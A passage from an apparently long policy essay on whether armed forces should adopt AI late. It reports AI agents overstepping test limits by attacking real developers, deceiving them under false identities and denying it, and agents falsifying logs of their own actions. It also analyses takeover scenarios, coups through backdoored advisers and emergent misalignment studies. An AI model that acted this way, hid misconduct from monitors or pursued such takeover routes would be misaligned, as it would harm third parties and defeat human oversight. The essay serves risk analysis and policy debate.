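In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Some advanced AI systems will have goals that their developers did not intend, and will seek power over people in order to achieve them.
2. People will resist, so the AI will need armed force of its own or a way to stop people from using theirs.
3. An AI that starts without force has to steal, build or borrow it, which takes great ability and may expose the AI early.
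4. Armed forces that hand weapons, plans or communications to AI remove much of this difficulty.
5. Long use of AI in civilian work, where failures usually do less damage, will show how it goes wrong.

If all five are true, armed forces should give AI autonomous authority only after long use elsewhere has shown how it fails.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) makes one of the best-known arguments that AI may seek power. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), the argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Hendrycks and colleagues add that competition can make an imperfectly controlled agent seem worth deploying, though they call their premises plausible but not certain.

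Also in 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would need a place safe from shutdown, which they might find by recruiting human allies or hiding their activities on a company's servers. Karnofsky thought AI could defend a piece of territory fairly easily if it already operated many drones and other military equipment.

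In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described a world in which AI runs factories, writes most code and would fight any war. AI systems also do most of the work of monitoring other AI systems, because events move too fast for people to follow. Christiano expected even a good future to reach a point where AI systems could take over if they all tried, so safety would depend on their not trying. He thought people would probably have survived if every deep learning system had turned against them at once in early 2023. Survival could become less likely as armed forces connect more equipment to AI.

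Automation could also affect whether an AI attempts a takeover at all. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* observes that classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. A weaker AI has to consider that it might fail, and Carlsmith expects less capable systems to have stronger reasons to cooperate with people. Access to weapons would weaken those reasons, just as a better chance of winning made the AI demand more in the earlier bargaining example.

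### Weapons, information and soldiers

The most obvious danger is that an AI controlling the weapons could fire on the people sent to shut it down, or ground the aircraft meant to bomb its data centre. It would have trouble holding power this way for long, because people do most of the work of charging drones and supplying guns with ammunition. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that a takeover would need robots more to operate human machinery than to serve as weapons. According to the paper, the AI would be most vulnerable to outside strikes while building this infrastructure. Automated weapons could protect it during that time. Autonomous supply vehicles would add to the danger, even though they seem harmless compared with autonomous artillery, because they would help an AI keep the artillery firing.

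An AI might not need to fire anything if it controlled what commanders knew. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* takes its title from the malware that fed false information to technicians at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. In its scenario, people keep giving orders based on false information on their screens, so they have lost power before any weapon is used against them. Military staff use reports to draw up target lists, schedule fuel deliveries and make plans, and an AI that did this work could send a unit to the wrong place without disobeying anyone. A rule that people must approve every strike would not help much if the AI had supplied everything they knew about the target.

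*AI is a bureaucratic technology. So is fighting war* argues that the important issue in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the bureaucratic use of AI in war, not whether Claude will run an army of robots. Small Wars Journal's *Corporate AI as the Military’s Weakest Link* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for starting to treat generative models as routine infrastructure rather than as fragile and risky. If these critics are right, a late-adoption policy that covered only autonomous weapons would leave out the systems that matter most now.

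Automation also removes soldiers who might refuse an order. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. But soldiers have carried out many terrible orders, so their conscience is an unreliable safeguard. They could still help stop a rogue AI without unusual courage or moral judgement, by noticing that an order made no sense, telephoning someone they knew, or walking over to a machine and disconnecting it. A force with few people would have fewer chances to do these things.

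### Ten units and one model

People in different units make different mistakes. If one model runs every unit, a single flaw can affect them all at once, which engineers call correlated failure. An invented example shows why this matters. Ten units receive a corrupted order, and each has a 0.5 chance of obeying it. If people lead the units and decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is:

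0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about once in 1,000 times

If one model runs all ten units, they obey or refuse together, so all ten obey about half the time. That is about 500 times as often as if each unit decided independently, although an average of five units obey in either case.

An attacker may need only some units to obey. Suppose three out of ten would be enough to seize a capital, and each has a 0.5 chance of obeying. If the units decide independently, at least three would obey about 95% of the time. If a single model controls all ten, they would obey only 50% of the time. But human rebels would usually face several units that had refused to join them, while if the model obeyed, none of the units would fight back. A 0.5 chance is also high for an order to attack one's own government. If the chance were 0.05, at least three of the independent units would obey a little over 1% of the time, compared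 with 5% for the single model. Shared software is therefore most dangerous where units would usually disobey, because independent units are then a good safeguard.

Real units are not fully independent either. Officers have the same training, hear the same rumours and watch what other units do. A coup often succeeds by convincing officers that it has already won. An AI could exploit this too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical armed force in which most officers consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. The plotters hack the adviser so that it tells all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already complete. People still lead every unit, but their decisions are no longer independent.

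The obvious remedy is to use several models. *War Claude*, a LessWrong post about the Anthropic dispute, suggests that the Pentagon use multiple AIs, none controlling close to half of its forces, with at least one open model and at least one from within the military. If three models each ran about a third of the ten units and failed independently, all the units would obey the corrupted order one time in eight. A commenter replied that the weaker models would be easier to hack, and that the strongest might persuade the others to join it in a coup. Models from different companies may also share training data, methods and suppliers, so they might not fail independently. Using several models would still be worthwhile, but it would probably provide less protection than it would if their failures were independent.

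### Coups by people

A person could use the same machines to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that coups are rare in mature democracies partly because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. With automated forces, a plotter would not have to win them over. The scenarios assume AI much more advanced than existed in April 2025, better than top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They describe four ways in which military AI could make a coup possible:

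- Flawed command: the machines obey one person, such as the head of state, even when the orders are illegal.
- Secret loyalty: someone at an AI company builds in a hidden allegiance, and each generation of AI passes it on to the next one that it helps develop.
- Hacking: someone with far better cyber tools than anyone else takes over or disables many machines at once.
- A private army: a company or a small group of officials uses AI to design and manufacture weapons in secret.

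The plotter could succeed without controlling the entire armed forces. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the rest did not intervene. Late adoption would block every route except the private army, since the others all require the state to automate its forces first. But late adoption could make a private army more dangerous, because the state would face it with older weapons. This risk weakens the case for adopting late if AI speeds up weapons development as much as Forethought expects. A government could partly address the risk by closely watching factories and AI companies, which doesn't require automating its own forces.

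Forethought's remedies mostly concern who controls military AI. It recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces develop it using AI from several independent projects. It also recommends that independent auditors with access to a model's training data and internal workings check it for hidden loyalties. Forethought also wants military AI to follow the law and sometimes refuse an order even when a leader insists that it is legal. This conflicts with what armed forces usually want from a machine, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. An AI that can refuse orders is less useful to a plotter than one that always obeys, but it is more worrying if its judgement is bad or its goals are misaligned. Human soldiers can also refuse orders, but an officer can replace a few who do without replacing the whole army.

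Even people who doubt that AI will ever seek power have reason for caution, because an AI perfectly aligned with one ambitious person would be enough for a coup. This worry dates back to at least 2013, when *Near-Term Risk* asked LessWrong readers to discuss killer robots as a threat to freedom and democracy. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) calls harm to democracy one of AI's most important risks and says it gets too little attention.

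Some critics of military AI reject the takeover argument. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) calls existential risks "speculative" and accuses AI companies and safety organisations of using them, along with talk of an arms race, to justify looser standards for military AI. It recommends using traditional safety methods and letting the public decide how much risk to accept. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) focuses on a danger that requires fewer assumptions about future technology. When machines replace soldiers, fewer soldiers die at first, so leaders risk less politically by going to war. Doubts about misaligned AI weaken the takeover argument but leave other reasons for restraint. Those reasons make a clearer case for limiting what the weapons may do and who commands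 them than for delaying adoption.

### Failures in secret

Late adoption relies on people learning from earlier failures. A limited incident that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic is often called a warning shot. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* notes that many people want more evidence before they support a halt to more powerful AI, and a warning shot might provide that evidence. But if the incident happened in a classified system, the people who could learn from it might never hear of it.

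Just Security's *The Double Black Box* explains that users and even programmers often cannot tell how an AI system reached a recommendation, and that outsiders cannot see how a government makes secret decisions. When the government uses such a system in secret, Congress, the courts and inspectors general find it harder to check the result, and the officials making the decision may not fully understand it.

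According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the public account of the attack on Hugging Face found that monitors of the models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was not running those monitors during the tests. Because the account is public, any company that runs similar tests can learn from this mistake. If the agents had been working on a secret military network, other companies might have repeated it. Even the supplier might not have known about it, since Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov.

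Armed forces can still learn something from failures they keep secret. They investigate their own accidents, and they could share classified findings with engineers who have security clearance. Publicity doesn't guarantee a response. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the world met early signs of AI deception and attempted escape with "a collective shrug", partly because they occurred in contrived laboratory tests. But a public failure is still more useful than a secret one because more people can study it, which is a good reason to let civilian use come first.

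A more serious weakness of waiting is that an AI might hide its worst behaviour. Christiano points out that punishing an AI for misconduct could teach it either to behave well or to avoid only the misconduct that people would detect, and he does not know which would happen. Some of the July agents falsified logs of their own actions, so the problem is not purely theoretical. Ten years of good behaviour in hospitals and banks would be strong evidence that a model rarely made ordinary mistakes, but much weaker evidence about what it would do once it controlled an army, because it would never have had that opportunity before. Late adopters would therefore also need ways to detect hidden goals.

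### Could training for war make a model worse in general?

Some opponents of military AI fear that training a model to kill or spy could damage its behaviour in unrelated work. They point to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect when they fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave badly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code.

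*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes a small test of whether military uses could have this effect. Its authors fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, separately on three sets of 3,000 questions paired with bad answers. Two sets encouraged eroding privacy, one weakly and one strongly, and the third encouraged rash autonomous action. They asked each resulting model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o score the answers. They counted an answer as emergently misaligned only if it was coherent, badly aligned and unrelated to the training topic.

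| Training | Emergently misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25% |
| Weak erosion of privacy | 0.25% |
| Strong erosion of privacy | 11.25% |
| Rash autonomous action | 0% |

The strong privacy result gives some support to the fear about surveillance, but the test gives none to the fear about autonomous weapons, though it did not involve weapons. The authors chose to test autonomy in general because they thought it was the point in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They call the test a proof of concept, and it does not support firm conclusions about the largest models.

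Their preferred explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training data, and fine-tuning shows it which one to play. An assistant that secretly writes dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways too. Betley and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training a model for lawful military work, with the purpose stated openly, might therefore do it less harm than training it to spy on citizens who have done nothing wrong. No experiment described here has tested that comparison. The worry hardly applies to a simple program that only recognises tanks in camera images, since it has no general behaviour to spoil.

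Developers might reduce the effect through inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions explicitly ask for the bad behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the request, which developers then remove. According to the LessWrong post, this method is brittle and does not eliminate the effect. Developers could also keep a separate model for military work. That would protect civilian users, but any damaged model would then be working for the armed forces, where it would be most dangerous according to the takeover argument. On present evidence, emergent misalignment is a reason to test military models for changes in their general behaviour, but only a weak reason by itself to delay adoption.

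### Narrow, isolated and varied systems

Many military systems could not plan a takeover. The Phalanx gun, for example, can shoot down missiles but cannot make long-term plans. Carlsmith accepts that specialised systems may be safer, because an AI with few abilities is easier to predict and correct. He also expects systems with short-term goals to have less reason to gather power. A drone that flies for half an hour has much less time to use power than a program that manages a campaign for months.

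However, armed forces may not keep their systems narrow. Carlsmith notes that general systems adapt better to new tasks, and that one general system can be cheaper to create and store than several specialised ones. A well-coordinated set of specialised systems can also behave like a single general one, and the Pentagon's Agent Network project could move towards such a set. The objection therefore limits the argument's scope. The argument gives armed forces little reason to give up their older defensive weapons, but good reason to be slow to put a general model in charge of many weapons or the network that connects them.

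Isolation also helps, because an AI outside a closed military network would have to break in. But even closed networks need software updates and data from outside, and the July agents escaped through that kind of connection. Isolation offers little protection against a misaligned model that the armed forces have installed themselves, because the model would already be inside the network. It might still struggle to coordinate with copies on other closed networks.

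Military equipment also varies widely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes AI-enabled weapons on platforms ranging from disposable drones to naval vessels and advanced aircraft. Taking over all of them would be difficult if each had its own software. But Forethought warns that if AI from one project designed most of them, it might reuse the same code, and a few flaws could then compromise the majority. Real variety weakens the argument that automated forces make a takeover easier, because several unrelated models would have to fail or conspire together. They would also need to trust one another, and a reliable way for one AI to check another's intentions might help people check them too. Armed forces would have to know what software their suppliers had in common to benefit from this variety.

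### Would an AI need the army's weapons?

A sufficiently capable AI might take over without any military equipment. Karnofsky suggests that it could earn money, recruit people, build its own robots or develop a biological weapon. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* considers an AI that secretly rules a country through human puppets. The country's soldiers would believe they were following lawful orders. Keeping armed forces free of autonomous AI would not stop such an AI.

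This limits the argument to AI systems strong enough to take over with an automated army but too weak to do so without one. Nobody knows how wide that range of ability is. If AI improves slowly, it might stay in the range for decades, and late adoption could prevent a catastrophe during that time. If AI improves in sudden jumps, as Goldstein fears, it might pass through the range in months. Late adoption would then help little unless people used the time to make AI safer. Khursheed and Turner's point that procurement lowers the ability an AI needs to take over would still be correct, but it would matter much less.

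Civilian robots more directly challenge the claim that automated armed forces would give an AI the physical force it otherwise lacks. A robot that can use a drill in a factory can probably fire a rifle, and driverless lorries can block roads or ram buildings. If civilian robots became far more numerous than soldiers, an AI that controlled them would have considerable force without needing any military systems. This challenge is strongest if companies automate quickly and armed forces do not.

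There is still a reason to keep armed forces separate. Factory robots lack ammunition, armour and jam-resistant communications, so an army that still worked could fight them. If the same AI ran the army, nobody would be left to fight the robots. The more robots a country has in civilian life, the more it may need a force that can act without them. That force would also need people who could repair its equipment, navigate and communicate if they had to switch the AI off.

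## What do tests show about AI in military decisions?

An AI that never sought power could still help start a war by giving bad advice, or kill the wrong people because an officer trusted it too much. The evidence on these dangers comes from simulated crises, experiments with people who receive AI advice, and a few real failures. This evidence gives armed forces reasons for caution even if the takeover argument is wrong.

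### Language models in simulated crises

The early studies used models that are now several generations old. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with the same model running all eight in each game. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation. They ran ten games for each combination of five models and three starting situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack).

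Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by scoring each action, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one, and adding up each country's scores for the day. When the game began peacefully, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. About 0.2% of its actions were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, had the worst results. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, and the reasons it gave for one attack included "We have it! Let's use it." The later training seems to make a large difference, though Rivera and colleagues warn that people can undo it fairly easily.

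Those games had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams to advise the US president in an invented crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire until fired on, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for targeting.

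GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Changing the players' personalities made no significant difference, even when the model was supposed to simulate pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths". Such a model could therefore badly mislead a planner who used it to predict how a particular enemy leader would behave.

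In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Every turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but didn't have to follow through. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more severe one and notified only the side that had made the choice.

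At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that a simulated accident escalated to all-out war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

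Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and never beat another model. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75%. Some opponents had concluded from its earlier restraint that they could safely press it, and it then struck on the last turn. Payne points out that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result is still a warning to buyers of such systems, because a model that seemed restrained in tests without a deadline might behave very differently in a crisis with an ultimatum.

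The rules of the game probably account for some of the aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne told the models that one of the two leaders had a high tolerance for risk and, in some scenarios, that the opportunity might not come again. A player trying to win under these rules has little reason to make concessions. Payne also had no human players for comparison, so his results cannot show whether people would have been more careful. As of December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a replication, and newer models had replaced the three he tested.

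A game without real stakes can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may treat the crisis as fiction. It can also make a model look safer, because researchers choose the situation and supply accurate information, while a real enemy would try to deceive the model. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than usual. These studies are good evidence that language models can recommend escalation and that small changes in a briefing can affect how often they do, but poor evidence of how often they would do so in a real crisis.

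### Can a person catch the machine's mistakes?

Governments often respond to such worries by promising that a person will make the final decision. That promise is less reassuring because people can trust a machine too readily, which is called automation bias. They may act on a false alarm despite contrary evidence, or overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning. They may also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice when it is better than their own judgement.

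In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described this source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

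People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The researchers estimated that they would do so 25% of the time, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% for those with the most. This pattern suggests that a short introductory course could make officers overconfident in AI without teaching them when to doubt it, although changing an answer is not a mistake when the advice is correct.

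Soldiers might do better than the public because they train for such decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers less often (14% against 23% in the paper's tables, but 6.5% against 11.6% in its text). They were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while this made almost no difference to the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

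This result is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training prevents automation bias. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right compared with 52% for the public, and Horowitz and Kahn had found that people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers. The cadets also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. Neither group had been awake all night or believed that lives depended on the answer.

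Even experienced people may not take a machine's reliability into account. Lamparth and colleagues told some of their expert teams that the new AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not. Neither this nor information about how well the weapon's crew had trained detectably changed the teams' recommendations for using it. With only 48 teams, the study could have missed a small effect.

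Making the machine more accurate may also make its supervisor less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes:

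50 × 0.20 = 10 wrong targets approved

The developer then improves the software so that only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong. The reviewer comes to trust it and now catches only 20% of the mistakes:

10 × 0.80 = 8 wrong targets approved

The software has become five times as accurate, but the number of wrongly approved targets has fallen only from 10 to 8.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) says requiring a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". The experiments support her. A person's approval is a safeguard only if that person has time to think, information that did not come from the machine, and permission to refuse. Its value also depends on how much error commanders will accept. Early reports described Israeli officers having only seconds to review the Lavender system's targets. Kahn and colleagues think these reports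 were probably wrong, and that the problem was the level of confidence commanders accepted as enough for a strike. If so, giving the officers more time would have helped less than changing the commanders' rules.

### The Patriot, Petrov and the *Vincennes*

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one hit a British Tornado and killed its crew of two after the system classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system mistook the plane for a ballistic missile. Horowitz and Kahn describe both human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and the organisation's usual practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews had trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

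An alarm is especially likely to be false when real attacks are rare. Suppose an air-defense battery tracks 999 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile, and mistakes only 1% of the aircraft for missiles. It will raise about ten false alarms for one real attack, so a crew that believes every alarm will mostly shoot at its own side.

A warning of nuclear attack is an extreme case of the same problem. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar later detected no missiles, and investigators concluded that the satellite system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds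 as missile launches.

Petrov could dismiss the machine's warning because he knew something about war that it did not take into account. But he later said he had been far from certain, and another officer might have passed the warning on. He could not have launched missiles himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done. The case is a good argument for having a person assess such warnings, but it does not show that the person will usually be right.

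People sometimes reject a machine's output when it is correct. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that people should always distrust the machine would therefore also cause deaths. None of these older systems resembled a language model, so the cases are evidence about how people and machines work together, but only weak evidence about how accurate modern AI is.

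### Agents that attacked real people in a test

In July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was also measuring how well AI agents could break into computers. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran its test 122 times between July 25 and 28, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none.

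In the worst case, described in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent found coincidental matches in keywords and internet addresses and wrongly concluded that two real software developers were part of its task. It disguised malicious code as an ordinary bug fix, submitted it to a public software project under a false identity, and created a second identity to vouch for it. It also sent the developers deceptive emails. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied any wrongdoing and substituted a new version. The developer refused to accept the code.

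AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The result is therefore a poor guide to how the models treat ordinary customers, but the conditions are more realistic for armed forces, because a military unit conducting cyberattacks would also need internet access and a model that did not refuse. The agents were supposed to attack only the simulated networks. Their mistake would have been far more serious if they had been attacking an enemy's network and strayed into a neutral country's hospitals.

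AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI (2026) says the agents caused no real-world harm, although Business Standard reports that some of their actions had limited effects. The test's instructions did not keep the agents within its limits, but the developer's refusal and AISI's monitoring prevented more serious effects.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later recreated the test in a simulation to examine why the agents had behaved this way. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other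 companies' models.

This weakens a common reason for dismissing bad behaviour in tests. A model that attacks because it treats its situation as unreal could do the same when the targets are real, as happened in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has noted that it may be in a simulation. Aggressive play in Payne's nuclear games should be taken seriously for the same reason, though it is less worrying than attacking strangers on the internet, because the games' rules reward aggression.

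### Tasks that machines do better

Some military tasks are safer without direct human control. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably. Under the Navy's manual, pilots stay out of the control loop but monitor the launch closely, according to Kahn. This works well because every launch is similar, engineers can test the computer thousands of times, and everyone agrees on what a good launch is. None of these conditions holds when a system must decide whether a van contains soldiers or a family.

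Defence against missiles can also require machine speed. Suppose that a ship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 900 metres per second:

20,000 m ÷ 900 m/s = about 22 seconds until impact

If the ship's last defence is a gun with an effective range of two kilometres, the gun has just over two seconds to fire at the missile. A person could not approve each burst in that time, but could decide beforehand whether to set the gun to automatic, and could switch it off when friendly aircraft approached. Automatic fire is easier to justify here because the gun protects a ship under attack and very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at that speed.

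AI can also save a great deal of staff work. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system with only 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting unit that had needed more than 2,000. This shows that the software is efficient, but not that it makes fewer mistakes. Commanders could use the staff time saved to check targets more thoroughly or to strike more of them.

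That choice largely determines whether AI reduces civilian harm. Guided bombs are more accurate than unguided ones, so an air force can destroy the same building with fewer bombs and less damage to nearby buildings. AI that recognised an ambulance or a school could reduce the damage further. But if better software halved the number of civilians killed per strike and the air force then carried out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Greater precision also doesn't protect people in a building that the software has wrongly identified as a target.

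Kahn is more optimistic about armed forces in general, arguing that they could become better than companies at managing AI's risks because they can control who uses a system, test it thoroughly and train its operators. The cadets' results give this some support. However, the Patriot crews also belonged to a disciplined and extensively trained force, and their training contributed to the accidents by teaching them to trust the system.

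### How much authority does the evidence support?

The evidence supports letting AI give advice that someone can check, such as a summary of reports or a forecast of which engines will need repair. Staff should form their own view of important questions before seeing the AI's answer, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. Advice on whether to escalate a conflict is much riskier, because nobody can check it against the outcome in time. Leaders who want such advice should at least ask several models, with and without a deadline in the briefing, and be suspicious if the answers differ.

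If AI recommends targets and a person approves them, commanders should measure how well that person catches mistakes. They could occasionally include a target they know to be false, with a safeguard to prevent a real strike. A reviewer who approves most of the false targets adds little protection. The results would also show how many targets one officer can properly review in a day, and commanders could limit the software's output to that number.

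The case for letting a weapon fire without approval is strongest for close defence against missiles, when a person has chosen where and for how long the weapon will operate. It is weaker where the weapon will meet many friendly or civilian objects for every enemy one. Armed forces should therefore judge such weapons by how many false alarms they produce in realistic traffic, as well as by how many enemy missiles they hit.

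The case for giving AI authority is weakest for agents that choose their own methods. AISI's agents ignored the limits of their task, so an armed force that uses similar agents in cyber operations should rely on network barriers and constant monitoring to keep them to their targets. Nothing in these studies supports giving AI any part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons. AI could still help detect an attack, provided the officer who receives its warning can check it against a separate sensor and is allowed to report that the machine is wrong.

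## Can a state afford to adopt late?

An armed force that gives AI little authority may have to fight one that gives it a great deal. Many US officials consider that the greater danger. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has stressed that his department historically deployed too little AI. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) declares that "speed wins". The strategy calls for a system that can get the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of their public release, and creates a board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. Thirty days is little time to learn how a new model fails, given that OpenAI took ten weeks in the summer of 2026 to discover what its own agents were doing.

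### Speed and mass

James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, argues for adopting autonomous AI quickly in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects AI to control the decisive early battles of wars after 2030, and predicts that any country that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. In his scenario, thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, attack on land, at sea and in the air, and software agents redirect them as the enemy shoots some down. Officers would write the orders beforehand, in a document that might run to tens of thousands of pages. Lacey would leave the decision to start a war to people but let machines respond to an attack without human approval.

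As Secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall made the same point: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, quote him in arguing that the United States should develop AI that makes lethal decisions independently. They expect Russia and China to do so because both countries are rivals of the United States and have shrinking working-age populations and leaders who may fear their own soldiers. Hill and Gerras also want arms control, but think the United States needs such weapons as leverage to negotiate it.

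Fast decisions help only if they are good enough, and nobody can fully test an AI for a war that has not happened. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds because companies have plentiful data, many chances to train their systems and a legal order to work in. War offers much less of all three. Lindsay revives an objection that the computer scientist David Parnas raised in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on the Reagan administration's automated missile defence. Parnas objected that the software would have to work the first time, against weapons the enemy could alter on the day of battle. Programmers sometimes flew to Navy ships by helicopter to fix faulty software, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

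Lacey's plan has the same problem, because nobody could test tens of thousands of pages of orders under real conditions. He accepts that AI might fail badly in situations outside its training data, so he also wants a well-trained human force. Parnas's objection is weaker for a narrow task such as recognising tanks, since years of war in Ukraine have produced a lot of relevant video.

Part of Hill and Gerras's case is compatible with adopting late. They want developers to show that AI can beat the best human commanders in demanding simulations, and they accept that decades of work might fail. A state could fund that research without giving the AI any authority in the meantime.

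### When combat outpaces people

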